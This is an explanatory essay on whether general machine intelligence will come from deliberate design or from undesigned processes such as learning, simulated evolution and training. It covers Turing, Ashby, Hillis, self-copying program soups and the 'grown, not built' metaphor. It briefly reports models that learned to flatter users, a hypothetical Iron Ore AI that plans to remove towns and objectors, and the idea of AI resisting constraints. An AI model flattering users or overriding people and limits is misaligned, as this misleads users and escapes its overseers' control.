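# Accident or Design: Which Is the Likelier Route to Machine Intelligence?

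## The argument that machine intelligence will not be designed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require thought in people. Its most ambitious goal is general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the domains in which people can, rather than in one narrow task such as chess. Engineers usually build from a theory, as when they calculate the loads on a bridge before anyone pours concrete. Human intelligence, by contrast, came from natural evolution, without anyone having a theory or a plan. A machine with general intelligence could in principle arrive either way, and people disagree about which is more likely.

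One position is that people know too little about thinking to design such a machine, and that it will come out of some process which they set going without grasping what it produces. The case for this has four premises:

1. Designing a mind requires understanding how minds work.
2. People do not understand how minds work, and will not soon.
3. Processes that involve no understanding can produce intelligence.
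4. Such processes are within human means.

If all four are true, then an undesigned route to machine intelligence is likelier than a designed one.

This list is reconstructed from premises found in the work of many authors, and some who accept the first two draw a different conclusion from them. Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* asks how anyone can engineer something nobody can define, and treats the question as a reason to doubt that a human-like machine is near. That would follow if design were the only route, but the historian George Dyson, quoted in *George Dyson on three laws of artificial intelligence*, says people can build something without understanding it, including a working brain. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claims about processes without understanding. Ignorance about the mind delays machine intelligence if those claims are false, but only changes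 how it arrives if they are true.

The claims that machine intelligence will emerge without being designed sound the least plausible at first. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* compares hoping that intelligence will emerge from the right general conditions to throwing spare parts into a box and waiting for a bicycle, but then concedes that people may already be setting up such conditions. The writers who made the idea respectable all had an answer to this objection, though their answers differ.

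### Teaching a machine instead of writing it

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the first of these answers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, and then asked how anyone might program a machine to play it well. He said he would be surprised if the program needed more than 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, but he did not argue that the lack of a theory made it impossible to write a mind by hand.

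Turing's alternative was the "child machine", a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, which the experimenter then educates. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and he hoped there would be so little mechanism that people could program it easily. He left open whether to keep the child machine as simple as possible or to build a complete system of logical inference into it from the start.

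Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations. If he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that will cure it. He therefore needs enough understanding of the machine to diagnose its faults, though not a theory of the mind.

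Chance still has a smaller role. Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, because learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Where many behaviours would do, trying them at random can work better than going through them in order, because a systematic search may begin in a long stretch that contains no solutions.

Later writers most often echo Turing's passage on what the teacher of a learning machine knows. In ordinary computing, the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict how the pupil will behave. The passage already makes the distinction on which the whole argument rests, between understanding how to produce a mind and understanding the mind that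 results. It offers little evidence, as Turing acknowledged. He said that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and reported having taught one child machine a few things by methods too unorthodox to count as a real success.

### How a machine can exceed its designer

One objection to Turing's scheme is that a machine built and judged by people seems unable to acquire abilities they lack. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby addressed this objection in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), which treats solving a problem as selection. Intelligence, on this view, consists in picking the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing the possibilities is trivial. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, which take 73 binary digits to encode, and Ashby calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand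 times a second. A child who doodles the equation by luck is not a mathematician, because the same child would just as readily doodle a false one.

Ashby argued that a small selection can set off a much larger one, in answer to the critic's objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. In his example, a man who needs a plumber knows of two and chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits (the logarithm of 50,000 to base 2). In the same way, a designer can specify the test that an answer must pass and leave a machine to try random candidates until one passes.

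Ashby's working example was the Homeostat, a device of four interconnected boxes that acted on one another through feedback. The goal was for four needles to rest stably in their central positions. Whenever they did not, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes, drawing on some 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. Ashby had chosen the goal but had not foreseen which combinations would achieve it. He concluded that systems built this way are "not bounded by the powers of their designers".

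Steadying four needles is a long way from thinking, and the theorem behind the claim is weaker than the slogan. It establishes that if such a system comes to rest, it does so in a state that passes the test, but not that this will happen within anyone's lifetime. Ashby saw that time was the serious difficulty and spent half the paper on it. If an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, testing every combination takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, more than any conceivable machine could run. If the searcher can settle each component separately, the number of trials falls to 100 × 1,000, or 100,000, which takes a little over a day at one trial a second.

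Most problems lie between those extremes, and Ashby listed what makes them easier. Earlier knowledge rules out whole regions of the search. So does continuity, meaning that a small change in the settings makes only a small change in the result. Where that holds, a searcher can often move directly toward the best setting without trying every one. Ashby thought Darwinian evolution would have gone far more slowly in a world where continuity was rare.

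Selection also requires a good test, because without one the selector picks the wrong thing. Ashby's examples make this condition easy to miss. He imagined asking a machine for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Anyone can write down goals like these, but a comparable test for general intelligence is harder to state.

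### Growing instead of engineering

The American computer scientist Danny Hillis came closest to holding the whole argument, and he reached it by stages. In 1983 he founded the company Thinking Machines to build computers with many thousands of processors working at once. Five years later he was still wary of the idea that intelligence might appear in a large enough machine. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) wrote that understanding intelligence was "difficult and probably a long way off". This, he wrote, made emergence, in which organised behaviour arises from many simple parts, seductive to would-be builders of thinking machines, because they would not have to understand what they built. But the idea gave them no guidance on what to build. For example, a builder who knows only that snowflakes emerge from water molecules does not know how to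 arrange artificial neurons.

Simulated evolution supplied the missing procedure. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used it to search for minimal sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The search tended to get stuck at solutions that no small change could improve, and he found that adding a population of "parasites" that evolved alongside the networks helped prevent this.

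In *Close to the Singularity*, a 1995 interview, Hillis described a similar experiment with whole programs. The computer generates perhaps a hundred million random sequences of instructions, runs them all, and keeps the tenth that come closest to putting words in alphabetical order. It combines the survivors by exchanging parts, adds some mutations, and repeats. Each generation takes a few milliseconds. After many thousands of generations, Hillis had a program that sorted perfectly, and more efficiently than any he could have written by hand. He read through its instructions and could not say how it worked. He told those who found this alarming that airline passengers already trust a pilot whose brain came from a very similar process.

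In the same text Hillis explained why he had given up on engineering a mind. He had once believed that engineers could build each piece of intelligence separately. He still thought so in principle, but he now estimated that it would take three hundred years. Engineers manage complexity by dividing a project into parts with agreed interfaces. One group would work on vision and another on grammar, and the vision group would set up further groups for colour and depth, until the project employed tens of thousands of people. Hillis saw every reason to believe that the brain does not divide so neatly. Evolution had produced it without engineering, and computers had become fast enough to imitate evolution.

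This reasoning differs from the four premises. Hillis argued mainly from complexity and only secondarily from ignorance. He did not claim that design was impossible, only that it would take longer than the other route. This weaker claim is enough to support a conclusion about which route is likelier, but it makes the argument depend on comparing their speeds. A forecast of three hundred years for one route is of little use without an estimate for the other.

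Hillis put the conclusion in its best-known form in his book *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998). In a passage reproduced in Petuchowski's *A Pattern in the Stone* (2015), he expected people to create an artificial intelligence long before they understood natural intelligence, by arranging for it to emerge from interactions that they did not follow in detail. He said the work would be "more like baking a cake or growing a garden" than engineering a machine. MIT Technology Review's review, *The Shaman's Vision Stone* (1998), reported his prediction that neural networks would compete for survival under artificial selection, with a result that the designers had neither planned nor understood. Times Higher Education's review, *Level-headed work* (1999), took the book to suggest that evolving computers may be the only way to get ones complex enough to have minds. The evidence for the prediction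 was still mainly programs that sort. Anyone can write an exact test for sorting and run it in an instant, which makes sorting close to an ideal case for Ashby's method and a poor sample of what minds do.

### How present systems are made

Today's AI systems are neural networks. They were not built from rules that programmers wrote out one by one, and for the most part they did not come from simulated evolution either. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers of its own, adds up the results, and passes a signal on to other units. These adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network can have a trillion of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the network's output is useless.

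Training usually works by gradient descent. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error E in its output, and calculates for every parameter w how much a slight increase in w would raise or lower that error. It then changes all the parameters at once, each by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the calculated effect of w on the error, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. The method relies on the continuity that Ashby described. Small changes in the parameters make small changes in the error, so the computer can keep adjusting them in the direction that reduces the error instead of testing combinations at random.

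A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict each next piece, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training on text also avoids a limit that Turing noticed. He observed that when a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, their number roughly limits how much the pupil can learn from the teacher, so the teacher needs other channels. Text is such a channel because every passage supplies the right continuation rather than just a yes or no.

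Researchers measure the computation these processes require in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second. A computer that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. The unit lets researchers compare very different processes. Whether a given search is within human means then depends on how many operations it would need and whether people could run that many.

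As of December 2026, the strongest models carry out long tasks on their own and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Nobody wrote the parameters of these systems by hand, and nobody can read most of what they encode. To that extent, Turing's ignorant teacher and Hillis's gardener were good predictions. But people chose much else about these systems. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview from October 2016, Hillis said that a person had decided how many layers a Go-playing neural network had and how many examples it saw. He called this a combination of human manipulation and learning rather than engineering, and he wanted to use simulated evolution to make those choices too. Developers of large language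 models still make most such choices themselves. They select the data, the network's structure and the error that training should reduce, all to get a more capable machine, an aim that natural evolution never had.

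## What counts as an accident

A claim that machine intelligence will come about by accident can mean several different things. Large language models and the human brain are both undesigned in some sense, though only the models had makers who were aiming at anything. At least four separate questions lie behind the word "accident":

1. Did anyone aim at general intelligence?
2. Did they choose the method on purpose?
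3. Did they know why the method works?
4. Did they specify the mechanism that resulted?

Whether people intended a result, whether they specified the mechanism behind it, and whether they understood why it works are separate questions. Bakers used yeast on purpose for thousands of years before anyone knew why dough rises. Someone who copied a human brain cell by cell would have specified the whole mechanism, but still might not know why the copy thinks.

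The table below applies the four questions to six cases. Most of them do not involve general intelligence, so the question about aim refers to whatever each case produced, such as a tame animal or a drug.

| Case | Did anyone aim at the result? | Did they choose the method on purpose? | Did they know why it works? | Did they specify the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
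| A bred dog | Probably not at first; yes for later breeds | Yes, for later breeds | Not before the science of heredity | No |
| Penicillin | Not when Alexander Fleming found it in 1928; yes for the later drug | Not at first | Not for decades | No, a mould makes it |
| A trained language model | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Natural evolution of human intelligence | No | No | No | No |
| An Internet that "wakes up" | No | No, people built it to communicate | No | Only the parts |

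Penicillin shows how the answers can change over time. Fleming discovered it by chance when he noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and was killing the bacteria around it. A team at Oxford then spent years deliberately turning the substance into a medicine. AI research has had unplanned findings too, and the same caution applies to them, because a lucky observation may have started a line of work that people then pursued deliberately.

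The dog is the familiar case closest to a trained network. Breeders know what kind of animal they want and decide which dogs will mate. For most of history, all they knew about heredity was that puppies tend to resemble their parents, which was enough to breed dogs this way.

The argument that machine intelligence will not be designed starts from ignorance about the mind. That ignorance is a good reason to expect that people will be unable to explain or specify the mechanism of a thinking machine, but it gives no reason to think they won't try to build one. Unintended emergence, in which general intelligence arises in a system whose makers were not trying to create it, therefore needs separate support.

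### Intelligence that nobody was trying to make

The best-known version of unintended emergence is a computer network that "wakes up". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) included this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as one of four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake". Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

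He thought that, among projects for combining people with machines, use of the Internet was advancing fastest and might succeed before anything else. As evidence, he said that administrators could keep complicated computer systems running only with help from the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. But in that example the intelligence belongs to the people in the groups, and the network connects them. A network that became intelligent in this sense would be more like a very effective organisation than a thinking machine.

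Vinge also expected surprise inside the laboratory, and imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". These researchers are trying to build an intelligent machine, so only the timing of their success surprises them. This kind of surprise is not evidence that intelligence emerged unintentionally, although writers often treat it that way.

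Vinge did not explain how a network would come to think. The Scientific American article that compared such hopes to shaking spare parts in a box offered a partial explanation. It argued that the Internet is more than a heap of parts. The network had about 15 billion active connections at the time, and much of its software exists to find patterns in data. Programs exchange messages with other programs, and what people click on changes what the software looks for next. According to the article, nobody knew whether a mind could come out of this.

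In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the scientist and novelist David Brin described an "emergentist" route, in which engineers combine many simple systems to solve particular problems and the combination turns out to have abilities that none of them planned. General intelligence might then appear in a system that nobody had designed to produce it. Brin thought this unlikely to happen in a military computer, where films usually set it, because generals and admirals like to have off-switches. He considered high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, a better candidate. He wrote that Wall Street firms had put more money into this kind of AI than all the top universities together spent on AI research, and that they worked in complete secrecy.

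The main objection is that size without selection gives no reason to expect intelligence. Billions of devices can be connected in an enormous number of ways, and very few of the resulting networks, if any, would think. As Ashby argued about random molecules, producing possibilities is trivial and choosing among them is the difficult part. Evolution selects by reproduction and training selects by error, but adding more devices does not select among the possible networks.

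Some selection happens on the Internet. Engineers keep routing software that delivers data quickly, and companies keep programs that earn money. But they judge each piece by how well it does its own job. Nobody judges the whole network by how well it reasons, so a version of the Internet that reasoned slightly would have no advantage over one that did not reason at all.

This objection only partly applies to trading programs, because profit measures the performance of the whole system. A program that understood companies, politics and human psychology might well earn more than one that did not. Slower kinds of investing would reward such broad understanding more than high-frequency trading, where trades last a fraction of a second and speed matters far more than breadth.

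Another difficulty is that an accidental machine intelligence would have to appear before anyone built one deliberately. If some techniques could produce general intelligence by mistake in a trading program, people who wanted general intelligence could use the same techniques, and they would have the advantage of testing for it. It was easier to imagine an accident happening first when few researchers openly pursued general intelligence and they had little funding. By December 2026 the most generally capable systems had come from companies that were trying to build them, and the Internet, though far larger than in 1993, had shown no sign of becoming intelligent.

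### Narrow machines that become general

Unintended emergence could also happen inside a single machine. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg distinguish two ways this might happen. In "spontaneous emergence", an idea they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with a narrow task becomes a general agent as a by-product of getting better at the task. In "accidental emergence", researchers build a general agent while believing they are building a narrow one.

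They call an agent general if it can act in many different kinds of situation. They define intelligence separately, as the ability to change the world in line with one's desires. By these definitions, a cat is very general but not very intelligent. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, is extremely intelligent about chess but can act only on a digital board.

Jebari and Lundborg argue that spontaneous emergence cannot happen. They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. A machine has a desire, in their sense, if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring about some result. They do not assume that the machine feels anything.

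Beliefs and desires differ in how an agent can acquire them. Someone can check a belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but looking cannot correct a wish for rain in the same way. A new desire must therefore come from desires the agent already has, and Jebari and Lundborg argue that it cannot apply to a wider range of situations than the desires it came from. A hungry rabbit that sees salad forms a desire to eat it, but could not derive hunger in general from that desire. Likewise, AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can give rise to a desire to move a certain pawn, but never to a desire to make paper clips, however well it plays.

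Animals with a wide range of desires descend from very simple organisms, but Jebari and Lundborg do not consider this a counterexample. They argue that natural selection widened those desires from outside, over billions of years, much as a programmer could, and that the organisms did not do it themselves. They accept that a machine could become general in the same way without human involvement. But simulated evolution is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it, so they conclude that general agents are much more likely to come from design than from natural selection.

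This answer also limits the argument, which works only against the idea that a finished chess program could develop wider ambitions by playing chess. Training is an outside influence too, since gradient descent changes a network's parameters whatever the network is already disposed to do. The argument therefore does not rule out a narrow training goal producing a broad machine. For example, people write about almost everything they do, and a network trained only to predict the next piece of a text can predict it better if it picks up some of the abilities that went into the writing.

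Accidental emergence is harder to rule out, and Jebari and Lundborg call it unlikely without trying to refute it fully. They imagine a system called Iron Ore AI, whose goal is to produce pig iron from iron ore and whose makers take it for a simple industrial program. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under towns and starts planning how to remove the towns and deal with the people who object. Jebari and Lundborg reply that machines usually have much narrower instructions than people imagine. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has no goal of cleaning a room and may just turn at a random angle whenever it bumps into something. They think that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build one like Iron Ore AI, and that nobody was close to doing so.

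Developers have since built language-model agents that carry out open-ended instructions, given in ordinary language, across many domains. Jebari and Lundborg were wrong about how far away general agents were, but they seem to have been right about who would make them, since the developers wanted generality and advertised it. Developers could still misjudge how capable a particular model is. That would be an accident of degree, and it is a more realistic worry than a factory program that has a mind without anyone knowing.

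### Programs that learned to copy themselves

Natural selection can replace a programmer only once something makes copies of itself. Copies that vary and compete then provide the selection that a growing network lacks. If such copying could start by itself inside computers, the case for unintended emergence would be stronger.

For a long time researchers wrote the first self-copying program by hand. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts how Ray put one he had written into a simulated computer called Tierra and let its descendants compete for memory and processing time. They diversified, and some became parasites. Koza, by contrast, found that random search could produce self-copying programs that nobody had written.

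Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether copying would begin without a hand-written ancestor or a goal. Their main experiments used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. The language was an extension of Brainfuck, a notoriously minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, and most of the others did nothing.

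In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, and ran the result as one program. It then cut the pair apart and put both halves back. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a running program could overwrite both itself and its partner. The computer also changed a small fraction of the bytes at random, but it never added, removed, or scored programs.

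Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. In one run the researchers traced in detail, the first copier appeared after about 2,350 rounds. A typical copier was a short loop that copied its own instructions one at a time onto the neighbouring program.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues checked whether the copiers had been present by luck from the start. After 128 rounds, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the researchers planted one hand-written copier in the soup, it took over in 22% of runs of that length, so an early copier would often have had time to spread. Takeovers were also about as frequent when the computer made no random changes. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs kept rewriting themselves and one another.

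Some of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that recognises a copier directly, so they could measure how long the first one took to appear. The earlier work had to wait until copiers filled the soup. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs on average before a copier appeared, compared with about 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. But random drawing needed only 450,000 programs when half the bytes, on average, were working instructions, and 94,000 when the researchers also made it easier for a program to begin writing at the right place.

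Interaction among programs was therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, though copiers could not spread without it. The comparison also shows how much a little knowledge can help, since people who understood the language made the random search about three hundred times shorter by changing which bytes it drew.

Self-copying falls far short of intelligence. In Ashby's terms, one success in 29 million is a selection of about 25 bits, and his secretary needed nearly 16 to find the plumber's number. Even slightly longer programs are too unlikely to arise by chance. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no copiers arise even after billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write in it by hand was 60 bytes long. They made a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier, but none arose there either. If every byte had to be exactly right,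 a random program would succeed about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The real odds must be better, because other sequences would also work, but the chance of success clearly falls fast as the required program gets longer.

Once copiers exist, selection can build on small improvements and no longer has to find everything at once. In another experiment, which simulated a real computer chip called the Z80, more capable copiers displaced earlier ones several times. But selection in these worlds favored only copying. Reasoning would have given a program an advantage only if it helped the program fill the soup with copies, and nothing in the soup was complicated enough for reasoning to help. The researchers list how much complexity can arise in this way as an open question.

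The researchers also had to build an environment in which programs could overwrite their neighbours, something engineers work hard to prevent on ordinary computers and the Internet. The experiments show that selection can begin without anyone writing the first self-copying program or setting a goal for the programs. They give little reason to think that selection is about to begin on the world's networks, or that it would lead to thought if it did.

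### "Grown, not built"

AI developers also describe their systems as undesigned, but in a different sense. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that appears and finds it hard to explain afterwards. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* reports that Anthropic researcher Josh Batson makes the same comparison. Futurism quotes Batson as saying that tracing what happens inside a model is closer to biology than to mathematics or physics.

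The phrase has also become part of an argument about the danger of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". Lawfare's review identifies the fact that AI is grown rather than crafted as one of the core sources of danger in their account. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, says that AI systems run on computers like other software but violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

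The most recent version compares AI with farming. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, published on 1 December, distinguishes technologies people build from ones they grow. Every part of a car is there for a reason that the engineer who designed it could explain. Nobody designed wheat or horses in that way, but Ruby counts them among the most important technologies people have ever developed, because people shaped them to suit human needs. This definition includes dogs but excludes wolves.

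These writers are right about the mechanism. A programmer wrote the feature that lets a customer add a tip to a food order, but nobody wrote the procedure a language model follows when it summarises a financial document. Amodei says that nobody knows in precise detail why the model chooses one word over another. Researchers have begun to work out parts of the answer, but they do so by examining a finished network, much as a biologist examines an animal.

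The comparison with growing also explains why developers do not always get what they wanted. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score, and the score is only a stand-in for the developers' intentions. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives flattery as an example. Developers wanted models that would help users, but training often rewarded flattering users instead, and some models learned to flatter. If developers could write a model's motives directly, they could at least try to put in the goal of helping, but with training they can only change what they reward and see what results.

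The metaphor is misleading about how much people decide. Amodei himself grants in a footnote that developers choose the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Sean Trott has used a version of the metaphor to explain why language models are hard to understand, but in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* he expresses reservations about applying it uncritically. He points out that people know the goal of the training and the procedure used to pursue it. For some models, the developers have also made the training data public.

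Developers' choices matter because they determine what training selects for. For this reason, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like breeding dogs than natural selection. Developers pick the text, the tasks a model practises on in later stages, and the systems that reward it. Breeders similarly controlled their animals' surroundings and bred them to get on with people, whereas wild animals had to survive whatever their environment happened to contain.

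Breeding is the better comparison, but it understates the developers' part in one respect. A breeder starts with a wolf that evolution has already equipped to see, run and hunt. A farmer likewise doesn't design how a plant turns sunlight into sugar. The developers of a language model start with random numbers, so everything the model can do comes from their choices and the data. Much of that data is human writing, so people did much of the thinking that the model draws on.

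Describing AI systems as grown can also create the wrong expectations about their behaviour. Eric Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) warns against the "creature frame", the assumption that a truly intelligent system will pursue goals of its own, try to preserve itself and resist constraints. People assume this because every intelligence they had met before came from biological evolution, where organisms that failed to look after themselves left fewer descendants. A trained network has a different history, so although it might acquire such tendencies if training rewarded them, nobody can infer them just from the fact that it grew.

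None of the people who say that AI is grown claim that it grew by itself. According to a column in IT Brief New Zealand, Yudkowsky says that people craft the technology that grows the AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports that he and Soares also say OpenAI and other leading companies are trying to build machines smarter than people at everything. Their warning depends on both claims, because they fear a machine that companies are working hard to produce but whose inner workings those companies did not design.

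Amodei's account of how his company began supports the claim about aim. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that in 2019 and 2020 he and a group of colleagues were among the first to recognise that systems trained with fairly simple algorithms got better at all kinds of mental tasks when given more computation and data, which seemed very unlikely at the time. Anthropic's future founders therefore expected broad ability from the method before they scaled it up further. They based this expectation on a pattern in results, as breeders did before genetics, rather than on a theory of how thinking works.

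Today's AI is therefore an accident in only one of the usual senses. Its makers aim at general intelligence and choose their methods to get it, but they do not design the mechanism inside. How well they understand why those methods work is less clear, and depends partly on whether people can understand intelligence at all.

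## Whether people can understand intelligence

The second premise of the argument is that people do not understand how minds work and will not soon. Some hold the stronger view that intelligence is beyond human understanding. If people just don't have an explanation yet, anyone who wants to design a mind has to wait for one. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that nobody can program a mind before explaining it, but he expects that people can find the explanation. If people can never understand intelligence, and design requires understanding, then only an undesigned route remains.

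Few researchers dispute the weaker claim, that people do not yet understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, describes a gap between two levels of explanation. Neuroscientists know a great deal about single neurons, and anyone can explain that Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice, but nobody can say step by step what the brain is doing between those levels.

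### Too simple to understand ourselves

The best-known version of the stronger claim is the American physicist Emerson Pugh's remark that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* dates the remark to about 1938 and gives its source as a book that his son George published some forty years later.

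A more complex brain can understand more, but it is also harder to understand. Pugh's joke holds only if the difficulty always exceeds the ability, and he gave no reason why it should. Ants easily lift their own weight, yet the same reasoning would imply that no animal could, since a stronger animal has more muscle and is therefore heavier.

Understanding something rarely means holding every detail of it in mind. An engineer who understands a processor with billions of transistors knows a few kinds of circuit and how they repeat. Understanding can also be shared. Thousands of specialists with written records and computers understand an airliner that none of them could explain alone. People who doubt that we can understand intelligence usually argue that a brain cannot hold a complete copy of itself and still have room to think about it. That is true of the details, since a human brain has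 about 86 billion neurons and far more connections, and nobody could memorise them. Pugh was probably right that nobody will ever follow everything that happens in their own brain, but a theory of intelligence does not require that, and it need not be a theory of the human brain.

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested more cautiously that an object as complex as the brain's visual system may be its own simplest description. He was considering how to describe the way the brain recognises shapes. It is easy to say what makes something a triangle, but explaining every kind of likeness that people can see might take so many words that a diagram of the brain's visual connections would be shorter.

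Mathematicians later made this idea exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Most strings can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by such a program. Von Neumann's suggestion therefore holds for most strings.

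Brains, however, have more structure than random strings. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while a brain has trillions of connections. The genome is too small to specify each one, so the wiring must come largely from rules applied repeatedly, from chance and from experience.

A short description also does not guarantee understanding. AlphaZero, the chess program, learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules, the training program and the random numbers it used describe the finished network exactly, because running the training again with them would produce the same parameters. That description is far shorter than the list of parameters, but a chess player who read it would learn almost nothing about why the network prefers one move to another. People can also understand something that has no short exact description.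 The exact positions of the molecules in a room have none, but temperature and pressure summarise most of what anyone wants to know about the air. Even if von Neumann was right about exact descriptions of the brain, there could still be a good rough one.

### Simple principles or many tricks

A good rough description of intelligence is possible only if intelligence has some general structure. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, treated this as a matter of degree. They used "intelligibility of intelligence" to mean how far anyone could derive efficient methods for general intelligence from a few simple principles, the way physicists derive results from basic laws. If intelligence is not very intelligible, such methods have to be a collection of special-case solutions. They studied the question partly because they thought the answer would affect how suddenly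 machine intelligence arrives.

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, was near one end of the scale. He said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby are near the other end. They think the mind is more like a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that evolved to solve the problems our ancestors faced.

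The word "efficient" in the definition matters because mathematicians already have a simple and completely general method of learning that nobody can use. Solomonoff induction, named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, predicts how any sequence of data will continue. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length L a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra digit halves the weight. It then adds up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation and predicts the one with the largest total. With unlimited data, it does at least as well as any method a computer could carry out.

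Salamon and colleagues point out that general-purpose learning algorithms of this kind fit easily into 100 lines of Python code, which they take as a sign that intelligence has at least some structure people can understand. But the method needs infinite computing power, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever produce another digit. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter found a related algorithm that searches for fast ways to solve problems. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method whose speed can be proved, plus a fixed start-up time so long that the algorithm is useless in practice. These results come close to defining ideal learning, but they don't show whether any simple method works on a real computer.

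The no-free-lunch theorems seem to count against simple principles of intelligence. If every continuation of a sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, every method of prediction will get half the digits right on average. A learner can do better in some worlds only by doing worse in others, so any successful learner must rely on assumptions that suit its surroundings. Human success might therefore depend on a great deal of special tuning. Salamon and colleagues argue instead that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have something in common that makes them learnable. Whether people can understand intelligence then depends partly on how regular the world is, and the world has many regularities that hold almost everywhere.

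If intelligence rests on a few principles, evolution should be able to make an animal smarter by adding more of the same brain tissue, as engineers can make a parallel computer faster by adding more of the same circuits. If intelligence is a mass of tricks, no simple mutation should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the numbers in the second half. Studies have found that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is not very hard to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system.

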